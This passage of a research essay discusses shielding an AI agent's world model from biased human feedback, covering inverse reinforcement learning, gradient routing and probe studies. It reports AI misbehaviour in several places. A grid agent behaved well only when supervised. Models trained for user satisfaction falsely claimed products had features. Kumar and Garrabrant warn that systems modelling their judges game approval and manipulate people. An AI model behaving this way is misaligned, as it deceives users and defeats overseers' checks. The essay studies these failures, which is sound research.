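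Feedback could help here because experts rarely demonstrate bad moves. A hiker who always walks around a forest leaves no record of what happens inside it, but the detour suggests that the forest is hard to cross.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, distinguish the real dynamics P from the expert's beliefs about them, P_A. Their method maximises the log-likelihood

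$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t;\,R,P_A) + \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where π is the probability of the expert's action a_t in state s_t under the reward function R. The choices depend on R and P_A, while the next states depend on P. If P and P_A have separate parameters, the choices can't affect the estimate of P at all. Modelling the expert's beliefs separately thus has the effect of a cut, without removing anything from the likelihood.

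Herman and colleagues give up this protection in their experiment by assuming that the expert knows the real dynamics, so that P_A equals P. A simulated traveller crosses a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. The learner has to estimate 45 parameters for the dynamics and two for the rewards. The two-stage method used for comparison estimated the dynamics by counting transitions. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations for a good estimate, predicted new demonstrations better, and came closer to the real dynamics. It also did better on a second satellite image, using the rewards and dynamics learned on the first.

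This is the most favourable case for feedback, because the traveller has perfect knowledge and chooses by exactly the rule the learner assumes. If the traveller had wrongly believed the forest to be impassable, the same method would have biased the world model toward that belief, especially where transitions were scarce.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a setting λ for how accurate the expert's beliefs are likely to be. They maximise

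$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t;\,R,\hat P) + \lambda\,\log \hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where P̂ stands for the expert's beliefs and also serves as the learner's world model. Dividing everything by λ leaves the maximum in the same place, so λ = 10 is equivalent to raising the likelihood of the choices to the power 0.1, as in a partial cut. With λ = 1, the formula matches the one in Herman and colleagues' experiment.

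In Wei and colleagues' first test, an expert walks from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner. From 100 demonstrations, each learner inferred how likely every square was to be the goal:

| Learner | Probability on the goal | On the goal or a square next to it | Impossible diagonal moves in its world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 | Many, in random directions |
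| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 | Many, mostly towards the goal |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 | Fewer |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 | Fewest |

With λ = 0.001, the choices count a thousand times as much as the transitions. The learner explains the expert's route partly by inferring shortcuts towards the goal that don't exist, which is another form of the footbridge error. The two-stage learner also infers false shortcuts, but these are random, because nothing corrects its guesses about moves the expert never made. A moderate amount of feedback worked better than either extreme.

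Wei and colleagues also prove that choices alone can't separate facts from values. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.5, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. A learner that puts the probability at 0.9 can lower its estimate of the action's immediate reward by 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 and predict exactly the same behaviour. Telling which version is right requires either the transitions or a prior.

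They then tried nine combinations of simulated robot and dataset, with λ = 100. Their algorithms did best in six, came very close to the best in two, and clearly lost to a two-stage method in one. Part of this success has little to do with the expert's knowledge, because a large λ makes the method fit the dynamics closely where it has data and choose the dynamics that are worst for the learner's own plans elsewhere. This discourages the learner from relying on predictions where data are missing, without making those predictions accurate.

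### What clinicians' choices add

*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for feedback. It assumes the rewards are known and uses the expert's choices only to improve the estimate of the dynamics. The method requires every action the expert took to be worth at least ε more than every action the expert avoided in the same state, and the actions taken to be within ε of each other. It looks for dynamics that satisfy these constraints while staying as close as possible to the observed transitions.

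They applied it to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each method's learned dynamics imply a best treatment for every state, and the table shows how often that treatment was near-optimal:

| Method | Original goal | Different goal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting transitions | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Herman and colleagues' method | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Constraints from choices | 1.00 | 0.97 |

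The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark measures agreement with clinicians' choices and the constraints force that agreement. The benchmark has to rely on those choices because nobody knows the true effects of these treatments. If clinicians avoided an effective drug out of habit, the method would learn dynamics in which the drug works badly and would still score 1.00.

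The simulated worlds are a better test because their real dynamics are known. In one type of world, the constraints brought the estimated dynamics 3% closer to the truth than counting did, and in the other, 8% closer. The decisions improved much more. In the first type, the share of states with a near-optimal action rose from 0.37 to 0.65. The choices evidently corrected the few probabilities that determine which action is best.

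Benac and colleagues also looked at a treatment that clinicians never gave in a particular state. Counting gave every next state the same probability, which at least reflects the lack of data. Herman and colleagues' method put all the probability on a single next state, so an agent relying on that estimate would be certain about an outcome nobody had observed.

Cutting discards useful evidence when people understand the environment well and instrument data are scarce. But joint methods can't distinguish expertise from a shared misconception. In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, participants who believed that stable ground was slippery gave feedback suited to slippery ground, and a joint method would have treated that feedback as evidence of ice.

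### Sound facts and a wrong aim

Even a perfect world model doesn't show what people value. Suppose people rate an outcome 1,000 times. Each rating equals the outcome's value v plus a shared bias b plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the ratings average 1. The outcome is worth nothing, so v = 0 and b = 1. The agent gives v a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its prior for b also has mean 0 but a standard deviation of only 0.1, because it assumes that people are nearly unbiased.

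The average rating has a prior variance of 1 from v, 0.01 from b and 0.001 from noise. Bayes' rule divides the observed average between them in proportion, so

$$E[v\mid Y] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01 + 0.001} = 0.99, \qquad \text{sd}(v\mid Y) = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{1.011}} = 0.10$$

The true value is more than nine standard deviations away. A million ratings would give almost the same answer, since the noise is already negligible. A cut higher up doesn't help either, because the whole error is in the suspect module, which a cut doesn't repair.

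In the earlier example of two instruments, the cut recovered most of the second instrument's offset because accurate readings of φ were available for comparison. No accurate instrument measures v, so the agent would need ratings of outcomes whose value it already knows. With 100 such ratings, also biased by 1, the estimate of v falls to 0.50 ± 0.08, and with 1,000 to 0.09 ± 0.04.

Such calibration is feasible for factual errors. If pedestrians say that the bridge is unsafe and the gauges indicate otherwise, the robot can learn how far to trust pedestrians about bridges, and a cut keeps their reports from affecting its gauge-based estimate of the bridge's safety. Calibration is much harder for values, because the known cases must also come from someone's judgment. An agent with accurate beliefs about the world and a wrong v can also pursue the wrong aim more effectively than a confused agent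 could.

### What the wall requires

The cut protects φ only if the instrument data contain none of the judgments it is meant to exclude. If 10 of the 100 readings attributed to the trusted instrument came from a source with an offset of 1, the cut posterior for φ is centred at 0.1 instead of 0, one standard deviation off. With 10,000 readings and the same share of bad ones, it is ten standard deviations off.

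A language model fails this condition from the start, because it learns most of what it represents about the world from text that people wrote. Image labels and medical diagnoses are human judgments too. A cut could stop later ratings from changing the model's beliefs, but those beliefs would already contain the errors that people write down.

The designer also has to know where the boundary lies. A statistician modeling air pollution decides which parameters belong to which module, but someone training a large network usually doesn't know which weights hold facts about bridges and which hold facts about raters.

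The world model also has to cover people, because the robot must predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them. Their past detours are the best data for that. A sensible wall would let the world model use detours to predict people's routes, but not to infer that a bridge is unsafe. The designer then has to separate two uses of the same observation, which is harder than separating two datasets.

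The agent's actions also affect what it learns about φ, because they determine what it measures next. If the actions depend only on its records, they don't bias p(φ|Z), because the probability of each action given those records is the same for every φ and cancels in Bayes' rule. But the actions can leave the agent with little information about φ, as with the robot that never crosses the bridge, and they can shift the pseudo-true parameter of a misspecified world model. The human model then influences inference about φ through the agent's behaviour, even though no judgment enters Z.

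A robot's actions also change people. If it always leads customers round the bridge, it strengthens the habit it has misread, and their later choices seem to confirm its mistaken interpretation.

### Doing without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for more research on advanced AI that models people as little as possible, or not at all. Their main reason is that human models make it harder to check a system's work.

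Kumar and Garrabrant imagine people judging whether an AI system's design for a city's transit network is good. Suppose one design in ten is good, and 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones look good to the judges. A design that looks good to them is then good with probability 0.67. Now suppose the system has a model of the judges and searches for designs they will approve, so that 90% of bad designs look good too. Looking good to the judges is then no evidence that a design is good, and the probability stays at 0.10. They compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

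They also worry about bugs, since a programming error that reverses a system's objective is worse if the objective refers to human preferences than if it refers to solving puzzles. A system with a good psychological model of people is better able to manipulate them, and one that encodes their values accurately gives outsiders something to threaten.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models is difficult. It isn't clear how to specify a useful task without them, or how a system that only proves theorems would lead to a good future. Even a puzzle contains information about its designer. Systems that model people may also perform better. Another objection is that people couldn't supervise how a system without human models reasons, because training it on their supervision would teach it about them.

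A cut is a compromise that keeps the human model but limits its influence. It would preserve some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want. Judges could examine the factual claims behind a transit design, such as passenger numbers or tunnel costs, knowing that approval had not influenced those claims. The cut would do nothing to prevent manipulation, because it restricts only what the agent learns from judgments. The agent would still plan with both models, and could use anything it knows about people.

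### Cutting feedback inside a neural network

A neural network has no separate φ and θ. Training on any example computes a *gradient*, which is how much the error would change with a small change in each weight, and then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. So a rating can change the weights that represent bridges.

The basic tool for preventing this is the *stop-gradient*, which passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turn it into a general method by giving each training example a mask m:

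$$\text{output} = m\,x + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(x)$$

The output equals x whatever the mask is. If m is 0, the example can't update through this path the weights that produced x. A developer decides which data can train which part of the network by choosing masks for different kinds of data.

In their simplest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that encourages small values. A second network, which saw only the half meant for 5 to 9, produced almost the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4, so little information about those digits had leaked into that half.

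In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small region of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted the region. After brief retraining on both ordinary and virology text, the model's error was higher than it had been originally, by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on ordinary text. The difference remained when they excluded the 20 routed items from the calculation, so the region had learned more about virology than the labeled items covered.

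This *absorption* could help a cut, because a developer can't label every human judgment in a dataset. It could also do harm by pulling useful facts about people into the region meant for judgments.

Their third test comes closest to learning from unreliable supervision. An agent in a small grid should go to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the supervisor can see whether it reached the diamond or the ghost only in some episodes. The agent can tell in advance whether the supervisor will see. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost under supervision and sought it out otherwise. Cloud and colleagues routed the two behaviours to separate modules and then used only the diamond module. With supervision in 5% of episodes, this did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much. They describe the setting as simplistic. The method also works only if the agent still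 behaves coherently with a module missing.

Blocking gradients alone doesn't make a cut, because it leaves the forward pass unchanged. Weights trained on instrument data can still come to rely on signals from the region trained on judgments. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) prevents this by setting that region to zero while the rest of the network trains on its own data. It also blocks updates to the protected weights directly, because masking the gradients passed between layers, as in Cloud and colleagues' method, still lets some layers learn from data meant for the other region.

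These two steps suggest a way to implement a cut in a neural network. Training on instrument data would update only the world-model weights, with the judgment region switched off. Training on human judgments would run the whole network but update only the judgment region. This would again be a plug-in cut, with one fixed world model. Carrying the uncertainty about φ forward would require several world models, each with its own judgment region.

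A cut is weakest in the parts of the network that facts and judgments share. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies similar masks to a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which components called routers send each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks. The method freezes the shared weights and trains separate subnetworks on hazardous and general text, but both kinds of text update the routers. That may be harmless when the aim is to delete hazardous knowledge, but in a cut, the routers could still let judgments influence how the network processes facts.

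### Changed beliefs or changed statements

How useful a neural cut would be depends on whether training on human approval changes what a model represents as true or only what it outputs.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared language models before and after training for user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants whose instructions stated that a product had the feature a customer wanted, stated that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. For one model, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature was:

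| What the assistant had been told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities the models gave to answers to multiple-choice questions. After training, the models' claims were much less closely tied to these beliefs. The researchers conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. But a multiple-choice answer is also an output, so the study compares two kinds of statement. It is also a poor test of stored knowledge, because the relevant facts were in the instructions.

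Researchers can examine a model more directly with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the network's internal activity. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed very similar. In one family of models, maps of where simple facts are stored before and after post-training had correlations of about 0.98 or more. When Du and colleagues copied internal states from the original model into the post-trained one, the facts almost always carried over. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had added representations as well as keeping the old ones.

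In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a similar separation in six pairs of models. Probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Several of the original models also misjudged whether negated statements were true, although probes could already identify the truth almost perfectly, but here post-training corrected the answers. In another experiment, 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news texts improved the answers about newspapers and textbooks and reversed them for chat messages, while the probes on the texts themselves barely changed.

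In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from every stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example dialogues, rather than during the later training on preferences. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with four public checkpoints. On a task that required keeping track of information in the prompt, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In another model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with rewards for code rather than approval, lowered answer accuracy from 0.59 to 0.51, with no detectable trend in the probe results.

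So far, post-training seems to change what models say more than what they represent about simple facts. If the same is true of training on human approval, a cut that protects the model's internal beliefs would protect the part least at risk. People would still hear the distorted statements, and the model's actions could be distorted in the same way. But none of these studies trained a model with raters who shared a false belief and rewarded answers that agreed with it, which is the case a cut is meant to handle.

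No experiment described here tests a cut posterior in an AI agent. The two-stage methods freeze a single estimate of the dynamics, and the routing experiments separate one topic or behaviour from another, not facts from judgments. A direct test could give an agent instrument readings along with feedback from people who hold a planted misconception, as in the trial with the icy ground. It could then score standard, cut and partially cut learners separately on how accurately they describe the ground and how well they infer what the participants wanted.
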